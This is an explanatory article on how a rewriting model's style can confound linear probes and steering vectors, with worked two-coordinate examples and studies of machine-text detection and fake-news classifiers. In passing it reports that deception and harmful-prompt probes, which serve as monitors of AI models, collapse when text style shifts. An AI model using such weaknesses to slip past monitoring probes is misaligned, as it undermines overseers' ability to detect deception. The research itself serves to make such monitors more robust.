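# How a rewriting model's style confounds probes and steering vectors

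## How a rewriting model's style enters a probe dataset

A probe uses a language model's internal state to predict something about the text the model is processing, such as whether a statement is false. A steering vector alters that state to change how the model writes. Researchers build both from labelled texts, and they often have a second language model, the rewriter, write or reword some of those texts. The rewriter has its own style, made up of habits of vocabulary, sentence structure and layout. If most of its output has the same label, that style predicts the label as well as the concept the researchers care about does, and a probe trained on the texts may detect rewriting instead of the concept.

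### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A language model splits text into pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) probed open models including Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. Researchers usually represent a text by the list at its last token, which draws on everything before it, or by the average of the lists for all its tokens. Either way, the text becomes a single point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

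A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a label from such points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a linear probe as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation vector, W and b are the numbers the probe learns, and g turns the result into a prediction. High accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, counts this among the method's main limitations, since the probe and the model are trained separately.

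High accuracy also doesn't establish that the probe has found the property named by the label. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes an experiment that trains a text classifier that doesn't use a certain concept, then probes it for that concept. When the concept and the classifier's main task were uncorrelated in the data, the probe's accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. As the correlation grew, so did the probe's accuracy, because the probe was using the main-task feature in place of the concept. A confound is a property that varies with the label, so that a classifier can use it as a substitute for the labeled property.

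The simplest way to get a direction from labelled points is to subtract the average activation of the negative texts from that of the positive texts, which requires no training. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did this with true and false statements and used the resulting mean-difference direction as a probe. To score a new text, the probe multiplies each coordinate of the text's activation by the matching coordinate of the direction and adds up the products, and a high total means "positive".

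The same direction can serve as a steering vector. While the model writes, researchers add a multiple of it to the activations at some layer: h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises the common ways to compute v. Activation Addition subtracts the activations of one prompt from those of another. Contrastive Activation Addition averages this difference over many pairs of prompts. Representation Engineering takes the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which they vary most.

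All of these recipes depend on contrast pairs, two texts meant to differ only in the concept under study. The most closely matched pairs come from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Each prompt is a multiple-choice question followed by an answer letter, and only that letter differs within a pair. They reason that confounding variables cancel because everything else is constant. But they also found that activations always separate by whether the prompt ended in A or B. If A were always the positive answer, the average difference would contain "A rather than B" along with the behaviour. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) therefore randomises which letter is positive. When both letters are equally common on both sides, the letter drops out of the average.

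### Why researchers rewrite texts

Most concepts can't be contrasted by changing a single letter. An angry film review doesn't come with a friendly version, and collecting friendly reviews separately brings in other films, reviewers and lengths. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) list length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing among the common differences between the two sides of a contrast, and they warn that the direction may encode such artefacts. Asking a language model to reword each text looks like the obvious remedy.

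One use of a rewriting model is to flip the concept in a text. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o turn negative film reviews positive while changing nothing else, so that "the worst movie" became "the best movie". In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) had it make harmful prompts harmless by replacing the dangerous part and keeping the grammar and length, which produced requests such as "How to make a bread".

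Rewriting models are also used to vary the wording of a text while keeping the concept fixed. For *RARE* (2026), a language model wrote five versions of each of 200 factual queries, changing the words and syntax but keeping the relation between subject and answer. Such variety can help probes generalize across styles. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) reports that deception probes with an AUC of at least 0.998 on clean data collapsed when the style of the text shifted. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Probes trained on varied styles averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles absent from their training data.

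Rewriting can also remove an existing confound. In studies of whether models detect that they are being tested, the test prompts tend to be multiple-choice questions and the everyday prompts tend to be chat queries. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, had a model rewrite chat queries as benchmark questions so that format would no longer distinguish test prompts from everyday ones.

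These repairs are sensible, but they can tie a label to rewrite status, meaning whether an item has been through the rewriter or is an original. This happens when a researcher rewrites only the texts that are missing or wrong in some respect, and quite often those texts all carry the same label. Rewriting also shifts the text. *Learn-to-Distance* (2026), which is about detecting machine-written text, models such text as human text projected into the region a model can produce, and treats requests like "polish" or "rephrase" as moving the output again.

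### The fault in two coordinates

Suppose that texts vary in only two ways, each with its own coordinate. The concept coordinate is 0 when the concept is absent and 1 when it is present. The rewrite coordinate is 0 for a human original and 3 for a rewritten text. The 3 is an assumption, but a plausible one, because a rewriter can change every sentence, while the presence of a concept may depend on a few words.

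In the one-sided dataset, human-written negatives sit at (0,0) and rewritten positives at (1,3), so the mean-difference direction is (1,3). Positives score 1×1 + 3×3 = 10 along this direction, and 9 of those points come from the rewriter. Negatives score 0, so a threshold halfway between, at 5, classifies every item correctly.

With both sides rewritten, the negatives move to (0,3), the positives stay at (1,3), and the difference is (1,0). The mark is still in every text, but subtraction removes it from the direction. Scores are then 0 and 1, with the threshold at 0.5. The two directions part company on the kinds of text that the one-sided dataset left out:

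| Text | Coordinates | Direction (1,3), threshold 5 | Direction (1,0), threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written negative | (0,0) | 0, negative | 0, negative |
| Rewritten positive | (1,3) | 10, positive | 1, positive |
| Rewritten negative | (0,3) | 9, positive (wrong) | 0, negative |
| Human-written positive | (1,0) | 1, negative (wrong) | 1, positive |

If the mark has size s instead of 3, the halfway threshold is (1 + s²)/2, a rewritten negative scores s², and a human-written positive scores 1. The probe misclassifies both exactly when s is greater than 1, which means the rewriter moves a text further than the concept does. If s is less than 1, the probe classifies both correctly. Steering is affected however small s is, because adding (1, s) to a model's activations pushes the model s units towards the rewriter's style for every unit of concept.

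Switching to another method of finding the direction helps little while the dataset stays fully one-sided. Marks and Tegmark point out that logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, tends towards the boundary with the widest margin on separable data. For clusters at (0,0) and (1,3), the widest margin lies along (1,3), the same direction as the mean difference. Their correction to the plain mean difference uses variation within each class, but rewrite status does not vary within either class here, so the correction has no such variation to use. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem with a different confound. Its steering vector contrasts a model's successes with its failures, and the failures cluster under one answer label, so the vector should, on mathematical grounds, absorb the label preference.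 Vectors from principal component analysis collapsed in the same way.

Suppose the imbalance is only partial, with 60% of the positives and 40% of the negatives rewritten. The mean-difference direction is then (1, 0.6). A rewritten negative scores 1.8 and a human-written positive only 1, so the ranking is still wrong. But the training data now contains all four kinds of text, so the errors show up immediately, with only 60% accuracy at the halfway threshold. Logistic regression can also find the direction (1, 0), since that direction separates the classes perfectly. Real activations are noisier than this, and a handful of exceptions in a large dataset may not be enough. The confound is still most dangerous when rewrite status and label agree on every example.

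### Why a held-out split cannot reveal the fault

The standard check on a probe is to test it on a held-out part of the dataset, say a fifth. In the one-sided dataset, that part also contains only human negatives at (0,0) and rewritten positives at (1,3). A rule that uses only the concept, a rule that uses only rewrite status, and any blend of the two all classify every example correctly. Cross-validation and more data drawn in the same way can't tell these rules apart, because every split contains only the same two groups.

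*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) illustrates the general point with pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. A small network did very well on new images with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes switched places, because it had learned to use location. Geirhos and colleagues write that as long as the test images come from the same distribution as the training images, it is "impossible to distinguish" a rule based on shape from one based on location.

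Wang, Wei and colleagues trained probes on seven models to tell harmful prompts from benign ones. Accuracy on a held-out fifth of the same data was at least 98.8% in every case, but it fell by 56 to 99 percentage points on two unseen collections of harmful prompts and by 4 to 21 points on an unseen benign collection. The harmful and benign training prompts came from different public collections, and the probes had apparently learned the phrasing of those collections. A classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on the held-out data, with accuracy from 84% to 100%. No rewriter was used on the training data, but whether a text has been rewritten can stand in for its label in the same way.

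Some common controls also fail to detect this confound. Abdelwahab and colleagues retrained their probes on randomised labels and saw accuracy drop to about 50%, which they took as a sign that the probes relied on a meaningful mapping. But shuffling the labels removes their correlation with the rewriter as well as with the concept, so a probe that detects rewriting would pass the same test.

### What each design leaves entangled

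A different arrangement of texts can reveal or prevent the fault. In the table, "neutral rewrite" means that the rewriter has to reword a text without changing the concept.

| Design | What the label is still entangled with |
|---|---|
| One side rewritten, the other original | Rewrite status itself, and with it every regular change the rewriter makes: vocabulary, structure, formatting, corrected typos |
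| Both sides rewritten under the same instruction (neutral rewrites of positives and of negatives) | Differences between the original texts that survive rewording, such as topic or source; any tendency of the rewriter to alter one side more than the other |
| Both sides rewritten under opposite instructions ("add the concept", "remove the concept") | The wording that each instruction calls forth, beyond what the concept requires |
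| All four combinations of concept and rewrite status, in equal numbers | Differences of topic or source that follow the concept; any part of the mark that differs between positives and negatives |

*RARE* uses an especially strict form of rewriting both sides. Each reworded query stops just before the answer and has to fit both the true answer and a false one, so both members of a pair contain the same reworded text and therefore the same changes from the rewriter.

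Pairs written to opposite instructions are less tightly controlled. Abdelwahab and colleagues gave GPT-4o a sentence from an old novel as a template and had one instance write a version that expressed ambition and another write a version that didn't. One pair was "I aim to reach a million followers this year" and "I need the followers to see this". GPT-4o wrote both sentences from the same template, so a probe can't separate them by whether they were rewritten. But the ambitious sentence also contains a number and a deadline. If GPT-4o tends to add these when asked to express ambition, a probe can learn them. Activations averaged over all tokens gave 87% accuracy on ambition even before the first layer had done any processing, so word choice alone is enough to predict most of the labels in these short texts. Ambition has its own vocabulary, and the accuracy doesn't show how much of the prediction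 depends on that vocabulary and how much on GPT-4o's favourite words. Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that subtle patterns may leak the label and that a test split from the same generated data may be misleading.

Filling all four combinations takes the most work because it requires both human-written positives and human-written negatives, and researchers often use a rewriting model because those texts are scarce. It is also the only one of these designs that includes both rewritten negatives and human-written positives, the two kinds of text on which the one-sided probe failed.

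### A changed concept and a left mark

A rewrite can go wrong in two ways, which need different checks. First, the rewritten text can fail to match its concept label. For example, a neutral rewrite of a threat can be so polite that it is no longer a threat, or a review meant to become positive can stay lukewarm. The text is then at the wrong position on the concept axis described above. Second, the rewrite can express the intended concept but add traces of the rewriting model's style. This moves the text along the rewrite axis, although its label is still correct.

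Reber and colleagues formalize this distinction by dividing a text's attributes into the target, those that rewriting never changes (such as topic and language), and those that rewriting may change without being asked to. Typos are their usual example of the last group, because GPT-4o nearly always corrects them, whether it is making the sentiment more positive or more negative. They observe that reading the rewrites helps to confirm that the target attribute changed, but is less effective at catching unrequested edits. To account for these edits, they use a double rewrite, comparing a rewritten text with a second rewrite that changes the target attribute back, so that both texts have been through the model.

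Relabelling also fails to catch the rewriting model's style. Abdelwahab and colleagues tuned a separate classifier until it agreed with more than 90% of at least 360 human labels, ran it over every generated example, and kept only the pairs whose two members received opposite labels. This guards well against rewrites that change the concept. But a rewritten positive that is still positive rightly passes, even if it shows strong signs of the rewriter's style, because its label is correct.

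The two failures can also be hard to tell apart after the fact. When Wang, Wei and colleagues tested their probes on harmful prompts that GPT-4o had rewritten to be harmless, the probes recognised only 8% to 37% of them as benign. The cleaning may have left some harm in the prompts, or the probes may have been reacting to the sentence patterns, which the cleaning kept on purpose. So they had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts while preserving the benign meaning, and accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. That makes failed cleaning an unlikely explanation and supports their view that the probes rely on phrasing. But the paraphrase replaced the old phrasing with GPT-4o's, and the experiment has no condition that separates the effect of removing the old phrasing from the effect of adding GPT-4o's.

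## Machine-written text as a direction in a model's activations

The two-coordinate example is based on the assumption that a rewriter moves texts along one direction in a model's activations, separate from the concept. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for such a direction by training linear probes to tell human text from machine text, with no other concept involved.

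### How well a linear probe separates the two

Quaremba and colleagues ran each text through Llama-3-8B and recorded the activations at its last token in every layer. They reduced each list of 4,096 numbers to its first 100 principal components. At each layer, logistic regression found the weights that best separated the two kinds of text, and scaling those weights to length 1 gave a direction v. To score a new text, they measured how far its activations h reach along v at each layer and took the average over all L layers:

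s = (h₁·v₁ + h₂·v₂ + … + h_L·v_L) / L

A high score means that the text looks machine-written. A single probe trained on all the layers joined together did about as well as the averaged version on familiar data and usually worse on unfamiliar data, so the figures below are for the averaged version.

The data came from four benchmarks with four subsets each. Every subset supplied 1,500 training texts and 500 test texts, half of them written by humans. Three benchmarks vary the source of the text, its language or the model that wrote it. The fourth, *TSM-Bench* (2026), varies the task a model performs on Wikipedia articles: writing an opening paragraph, extending a paragraph, summarising, or changing the style of a passage. Quaremba and colleagues compared their probes with 16 other detectors, which ranged from formulas based on how predictable a text's words are to a fully retrained classifier.

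| Benchmark | What differs between subsets | AUC on the training subset's own test texts | AUC after training on another subset | Lead over the best trained rival on unfamiliar subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectRL | Source (arXiv, Reddit, Yelp, news) | 1.000 | 0.944–0.990 | 0.4–7.5 points |
| MultiSocial | Language (English, German, Russian, Chinese) | 0.921–0.957 | 0.870–0.932 | 4.0–5.1 points |
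| RAID | Writing model (Cohere, GPT-4, Llama, Mistral) | 0.971–0.995 | 0.927–0.991 | 1.5–3.2 points |
| TSM-Bench | Wikipedia task | 0.896–0.978 | 0.809–0.951 | 7.2–11.9 points |

The headline gain of 11 points on unfamiliar data (a point is 0.01 AUC) is near the top of the range, and the 16 leads average 5.7 points. All these transfers also stay within one benchmark, so the training and test texts share any quirks in how its compilers collected and cleaned them.

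Quaremba and colleagues plotted Wikipedia texts along the first two principal components of each layer. Human and machine texts overlapped in the first layer, but a straight line could separate them from about layer 6 onwards. Nonlinear probes did worse than linear ones, and their scores fell as they became more complex. Quaremba and colleagues take this as evidence that the boundary is mostly linear. Complex classifiers also overfit more easily, so the boundary could still be curved, but the result suggests that a linear probe loses little.

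The activations of machine texts also occupy fewer dimensions than those of human texts in most of the middle and later layers, and more of their variation lies along a few dominant directions. If the same is true of rewrites, then when only one side of a dataset is rewritten, that side's activations will be more tightly clustered as well as shifted.

The direction seems to be partly shared between datasets. Quaremba and colleagues compared the directions from all 16 subsets at layer 16 by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Similarity was high within each benchmark, including between the four writing models in RAID, and moderate between benchmarks. So a concept probe that has learned one rewriter's style may also respond to text from other models. But Quaremba and colleagues caution that their results do not establish a universal machine-text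 direction, because activations contain many possible confounds.

### What happens when a model edits human text

Most of these benchmark texts were new compositions, whereas a rewriter starts from an existing text. The closest match is the style-transfer task in TSM-Bench, in which a model makes small edits to short passages that broke Wikipedia's rule on a neutral point of view. The probe's AUC here was 0.896, its lowest on the kind of data it was trained on, compared with 0.792 for the best competing method. Probes trained on one of the other three Wikipedia tasks, without any examples of this kind of editing, still averaged 0.856 on style transfer. A light rewrite must therefore share much of its trace with text that a model composes from scratch.

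DetectRL also includes machine text paraphrased to evade detectors. The probe scored 0.9999 on it and a retrained RoBERTa classifier scored 0.9992, so we can learn little from comparing them. Because these texts were machine-written before the paraphrase, the results show that rewording need not hide a machine origin. They don't show what rewording does to text a human wrote.

Quaremba and colleagues tested the probe on APT-Eval, a collection of human texts that language models have polished to different degrees. They drew 200 texts from each of four levels of editing, from extremely minor to major, and compared the probe's score with three measures of how much each text had changed: similarity of meaning, changes in characters and changes in shared words. The score correlated strongly with all three. The probe was trained only on texts labelled human or machine, yet it scored more heavily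 edited texts as more machine-like.

In a follow-up, Quaremba and colleagues used two thresholds on the score to sort texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated, with 84.8% accuracy. The method classified fully generated texts almost perfectly but was weaker on edited texts, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.75, and on human texts, with 0.81. The test set had only 200 texts, and the researchers call the analysis preliminary.

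Asking a rewriter to sound human may not remove much of the trace. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) had Gemini reword 2,500 machine texts from each of two datasets to make them more human while changing less than 30% of the tokens. With this plain instruction, at most 8.7% of the texts passed as human. When the prompt listed the features that had marked a text as machine-written, and they repeated the process three times, 60% to 100% passed. A researcher who wants rewrites without the trace would therefore need to know which features to remove and check that removing them didn't change the concept.

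### Small datasets and uneven edits

On one subset from each benchmark, Quaremba and colleagues' probes got close to peak performance with only 10 to 100 labelled texts. They had fitted the principal components on the full training set, which could have helped, but the curves looked nearly the same when they used the full activations instead.

Datasets for concept probes are often larger than that. *RARE*, for example, started from 200 queries, more than these probes needed to find the machine-text direction. So in a one-sided dataset, a few dozen pairs may be enough for a probe to learn the rewriter's style. The probe would reach high held-out accuracy early, and a researcher might conclude that the concept is easy to find.

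Quaremba and colleagues measured how reliably the rewriter's mark can be detected, but even a small shift can give an AUC near 1 if it is very consistent. Their results therefore don't establish whether the mark is larger than a concept's shift, which was the condition for the one-sided probe to fail in the two-coordinate example. Comparing the two sizes would require measuring both shifts in the same activations.

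Because the style component is linked to edit strength, it can remain in the mean difference even when every text has been through the rewriter. Suppose the negatives are light paraphrases at (0,1), while the positives needed heavy changes to introduce the concept and sit at (1,3). The mean difference is (1,2), which includes two units of style. Counting the rewritten texts on each side would not reveal this. Measuring the edit distance between each original and its rewrite, then comparing the distributions for positives and negatives, is a better check.

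Uneven editing can also lead people to misinterpret a probe's score. Among rewritten positives, the most heavily edited texts may score highest because they show the rewriting model's style most strongly. A researcher who treats the score as the intensity of anger or deception would then partly be measuring how much the model changed each text.

### Could the last token explain the separation?

Probes that read only the last token are vulnerable to a simpler artefact, the character a text ends with. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found this while testing probes on 113 datasets. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT-3.5 texts, a single feature told the two apart with an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to full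 stops and other punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. An ordinary logistic-regression probe also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text.

Quaremba and colleagues also read the last token, so the same artefact could have inflated their results. Three of their side experiments suggest that it explains little of the separation, at least on the data they cover:

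- On the four TSM-Bench tasks, probes using only the first layer had AUCs of about 0.54 to 0.63, against 0.90 to 0.98 for the full method. Activations in the first layer still depend heavily on the last token itself, so a difference in final punctuation should already have shown up there.
- Averaging the activations over all tokens, which gives the final one little weight, left AUCs of about 0.79 to 0.96 on the same tasks. The losses were largest for paragraph extension and style transfer.
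- On scientific texts from arXiv, the probe reached 0.993 when it had only 200 characters to work with. A text cut at a fixed length usually stops mid-sentence, whoever wrote it.

These experiments provide less evidence about formatting elsewhere in a text. The probe scored 1.000 on all four DetectRL sources, and a perfect score can be a sign of confounds. Dugan and colleagues suspected confounds when every detector they trained was nearly perfect on academic peer reviews, so they looked at which features the detectors used. One feature, for double colons after bold section headings, was active in 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 GPT-4o reviews. Another responded to the word "thorough", which was far more common in reviews by Llama.

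Dugan and colleagues question whether such cues are spurious. If a formatting quirk appears consistently in AI text, it is reasonable for a detector to use it. The dispute hardly matters for a concept probe, because neither a double colon nor the word "thorough" is the concept being probed. Some cues are easier to remove than others, though. A script can strip trailing spaces and Markdown from both sides of a dataset in seconds, but it can't remove a preference for certain words and sentence structures.

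Their work also gives some independent support for a machine-text signal in ordinary language models. They took features from Gemma-2-2B without retraining it and trained only a simple classifier on each feature's strongest response anywhere in the text, so the last token had no special role. On a collection with unfamiliar texts, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.856 for a version of Gemma they had retrained as a detector. But many of the classifier's top features tracked subject matter, such as HTML attributes and software licences, so part of what looks like machine style may be topic.

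### From detection to steering

In steering, as the two-coordinate example showed, even a small mark enters the model's activations along with the concept. Write the steering vector as v = c + s·r, where c is the concept, r is the rewriter's style and s is again the size of the mark. At its final step, a language model gives each possible next token a score by multiplying the last activations by that token's list of weights, w. Adding αv to those activations changes the token's score by

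α(w·v) = α(w·c) + αs(w·r)

The first term raises the scores of words that express the concept, and the second raises the scores of words the rewriter favours, whether or not they relate to the concept. The formula is exact only when the vector is added just before this final multiplication. Researchers usually intervene in earlier layers, and later layers can amplify or dampen either part, so whether the style reaches the output has to be tested experimentally.

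Some experiments on personalised writing deliberately build steering vectors from a contrast in which only one side is machine-written. In *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected texts that a user had written in response to various prompts and had GPT-3.5 answer the same prompts. They subtracted the average last-token activation of the GPT-3.5 answers from that of the user's texts, then added the result to Llama-2-7B-chat's activations as it generated text. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) uses a similar contrast between a user's answers and a model's, on the reasoning that subtraction removes the shared content and leaves the style.

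Zhang and colleagues scored the output by its word overlap with what the user had actually written. Adding the vector raised the overlap from 0.251 to 0.283 for paraphrased tweets but only from 0.2056 to 0.2060 for abstracts. Subtracting it lowered the scores below those of the unsteered model. So a direction computed as human texts minus machine texts can move a model's writing closer to the user's or further from it.

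Zhang and colleagues describe the GPT-3.5 answers as free of style, which is doubtful given how easily probes recognise machine text. Their vector points both towards the user's style and away from GPT-3.5's, and the subtraction can't separate the two. The lower scores under negative steering are consistent with a push towards GPT-3.5's style, but they show only that the output moved away from the user's. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether it came to resemble GPT-3.5's. In a concept dataset with rewritten positives, the contrast is reversed, so adding the vector would push the output towards the rewriter's style.

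They also tried steering with rewritten texts, in a case study of one user's news headlines. GPT rewrote the headlines to end in exclamation marks, and they recalculated the vector from the rewrites. A steered headline about teenagers online then ended with "A Must-Read for Parents!" When GPT removed colons and subheadings instead, the steered headline had no colon. The vector carried GPT's changes into new output. The researchers had asked for these changes and did not check for others.

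### Steering along an authorship direction

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, steered the model with a vector that contrasts its own texts with texts by people. They asked the model who had written each of a set of summaries and continuations. From the 290 pairs on which it judged both texts correctly, they computed the average difference in activations and scaled it to length 1.

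Adding this vector at layers 14 to 16 made the model claim authorship of every text in the test, including the human-written ones, and subtracting it made the model deny authorship of them all. In an open-ended test, the unsteered model attributed a passage about election lawsuits to a journalist, while the steered model replied, "I think that I wrote this!" Removing the direction from the activations cut authorship claims from about 50% to under 30%. Adding the vector only to the tokens of the text being judged, and not to those of the model's answer, could also change the verdict.

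These experiments measured what the model said about authorship, not whether steering made its prose more typical of Llama. Because the prompts asked for a judgement, the vector probably represents a good deal of "I wrote this" as well as the qualities of the text. It was still partly stylistic, since the texts that activated it most were cheery and conversational, while those at the opposite end were unpleasant or technically complex. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that training had taught the model to produce the first kind of text and avoid the second.

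A concept vector for friendliness could easily capture the same qualities from a rewriter. The researcher would see friendlier output and conclude that steering had worked, without knowing how much of the change was just a chat model's usual style.

### A test with three vectors

None of these steering experiments measures a concept and a rewriter's style separately. A test that does so needs the original dataset plus one extra set of texts, neutral rewrites of the human-written negatives. It compares three vectors:

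1. The concept vector, v_c, is the average activation of the rewritten positives minus that of the original negatives.
2. The style vector, v_r, is the average activation of the neutral rewrites minus that of the same original negatives.
3. The projected vector, v_p, is the concept vector without the part that lies along the style vector: v_p = v_c − [(v_c·v_r)/(v_r·v_r)] v_r.

Ackerman and Panickssery also used projection to remove a different confound. Before steering, they projected a "nuisance" vector out of their authorship vector. They built the nuisance vector from prompts that made the model answer "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", or use words such as "I" and "she".

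In the two-coordinate example, v_c is (1,3), v_r is (0,3) and v_p is (1,0). If the concept vector is contaminated and the two parts really are separate, the steered texts should score as follows:

| Vector added | Concept score | Rewriter-style score |
|---|---|---|
| Concept vector | Rises | Rises |
| Style vector | Stays level | Rises |
| Projected vector | Rises | Stays level |

If the concept vector raises only the concept score, the contamination does not affect the output, even if a probe can detect it. If the style vector raises the concept score, either the neutral rewrites were not actually neutral or the concept overlaps with the rewriter's ordinary style.

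Style and concept have to be scored without the vectors, because projecting a steered text back onto v_r would mostly confirm that the researcher had added v_r. A separate classifier, trained on other originals and rewrites, gives a fairer style score. *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a more detailed method, which steers along single features and has GPT-4o report how the text changed. People or a judging model can rate the concept, but the judge should not be the rewriter, which might score its own style as the concept.

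The vectors are best compared at settings of α that give the same concept score, because comparing them at equal length would be misleading. Scaled to length 1, the concept vector (1,3) moves a text by only 0.32 units of concept and 0.95 units of style, while the projected vector moves it by 1 unit of concept and none of style. A random vector would be a good additional control, because Zhang and colleagues found that adding a vector too strongly disrupts the writing, and damaged text could shift a style score by itself.

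Projecting out the style direction can also remove part of the concept when the two overlap. Suppose the concept is politeness and the rewriter tends to make everything more polite. The originals are at (0,0), their neutral rewrites at (0.6,0.8), and the texts rewritten to be polite at (1,0.8), so the concept vector is (1,0.8). Projecting out (0.6,0.8) leaves about (0.26,−0.19). This removes much of the politeness, and the vector now pushes the output away from the rewriter's style, perhaps towards blunter or rougher prose. A weak concept score after projection could therefore mean that the original vector was mostly style, or that projection removed part of the concept.

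Subtracting the whole style vector avoids this distortion. In the politeness example it gives (0.4,0), which is shorter than the full concept but points in the right direction. The original negatives cancel, leaving the average of the polite rewrites minus the average of the neutral ones. A researcher would get the same direction by rewriting both sides from the start. The result still depends on the two rewriting instructions leaving equal stylistic marks on the text.

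## Fake-news detectors that flagged machine-written text

Quaremba and colleagues trained their probes to recognise machine authorship, but a classifier can also learn to do this by accident while being trained for another task. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) describes an early, clear case. The researchers trained classifiers to tell false news from true. Every machine-written article in the training data was false, so the classifiers learned to treat machine authorship as a sign of falsehood.

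The experiment dates from ChatGPT's first year, and its detectors were BERT and four related models, all small language models from 2018 to 2020. Despite its age, it is still useful because the study and its follow-up report accuracy separately for four kinds of text, namely true and false articles written by humans and true and false articles written by machines.

### Machine-written articles on one side only

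Su and colleagues started from FakeNewsNet, a collection of human-written articles about celebrities (GossipCop) and politics (PolitiFact). They gave ChatGPT the title and description of an article and told it to write a fake one. Given a prompt about Kim Kardashian and Kanye West installing a panic room, for example, ChatGPT wrote a story about a panic room and a home spa. This produced 4,084 machine-written fakes for the enlarged dataset GossipCop++ and 97 for PolitiFact++, matching the number of human-written fakes in each. None of the real news was machine-written.

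The researchers tried to make the machine-written fakes resemble human-written ones in style. They measured similarity with MAUVE, which compares two collections of text and approaches 100% as they become alike. Articles generated from a bare request for fake news scored 1.2% on GossipCop and 3.1% on PolitiFact. Adding titles and descriptions to the prompts raised the score to about 72% on both, which was still far too low to stop detectors from flagging machine-written text.

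They then fine-tuned ten detectors, a large and a base version of each of the five models. The results below come from detectors trained on GossipCop++, with PolitiFact++ used to test them on unfamiliar news. The next section describes the last row, which was added later.

| Test articles | Correct on GossipCop++ | Correct on PolitiFact++ |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written real | 80–93% | 30–91% |
| Human-written fake | 56–78% | 30–68% |
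| Machine-written fake | 98–100% | 99–100% |
| Real, paraphrased by ChatGPT | 24–58% | 26–60% |

### The test on paraphrased real news

Near-perfect scores on machine-written fakes don't prove that the detectors were using authorship, because human-written fakes might just be harder to spot. To test this, Su and colleagues had ChatGPT write neutral paraphrases of real news, which gave them machine-written articles that were true. RoBERTa-large classified 81% of the human-written real articles in GossipCop++ as real, but only 24% of the paraphrased ones.

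Bad paraphrasing is an unlikely explanation. Originals and paraphrases scored 0.95 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. Two of the researchers also compared 100 pairs from each dataset and rated both versions between 4.5 and 4.7 out of 5 for readability, authenticity and news style. Independent raters would have been better, but the ratings suggest that someone checking rewrites by eye can easily miss a difference that determines how a classifier labels the text.

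Su and colleagues report 132 of these paraphrases for GossipCop++ and 8,168 for PolitiFact++, which would be odd given the sizes of the two datasets. The follow-up's data table gives 4,169 for GossipCop++ and 132 for PolitiFact++, and lists 8,168 as the number of human-written real articles in GossipCop++. So the original sentence has the datasets swapped, and its 8,168 comes from the wrong column.

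Overall accuracy gave no hint of the problem. Real articles made up half of the original test set, and each kind of fake a quarter:

overall accuracy = ½ (human real) + ¼ (human fake) + ¼ (machine fake)

ALBERT-large caught only 56% of the human-written fakes, but its overall accuracy was 85% because it correctly classified 93% of real news and 99% of machine-written fakes. The test set contained no paraphrased real news, so overall accuracy didn't reflect performance on it. If half of the real test articles had been paraphrases, RoBERTa-large's overall accuracy would have been about 71% instead of 85%.

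### Changing who wrote the training articles

The original study had no detector trained without machine-written fakes, so it couldn't show how much of the failure they had caused. Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, supplied that comparison. They kept the balance of real and fake news constant and varied who had written each side. These are their results for RoBERTa-large on GossipCop++, as the percentage of each group the detector classified correctly:

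| Real news in training | Fake news in training | Human real | Human fake | Paraphrased real | Machine fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 83.7 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 85.4 |
| Human | One third machine | 77.3 | 80.4 | 21.5 | 99.6 |
| Human | Half machine | 80.7 | 75.4 | 19.5 | 99.8 |
| Human | All machine | 97.6 | 12.1 | 19.8 | 99.8 |
| All paraphrased | Human | 29.0 | 92.2 | 94.7 | 4.4 |
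| Half paraphrased | Half machine | 66.6 | 84.0 | 86.8 | 99.3 |

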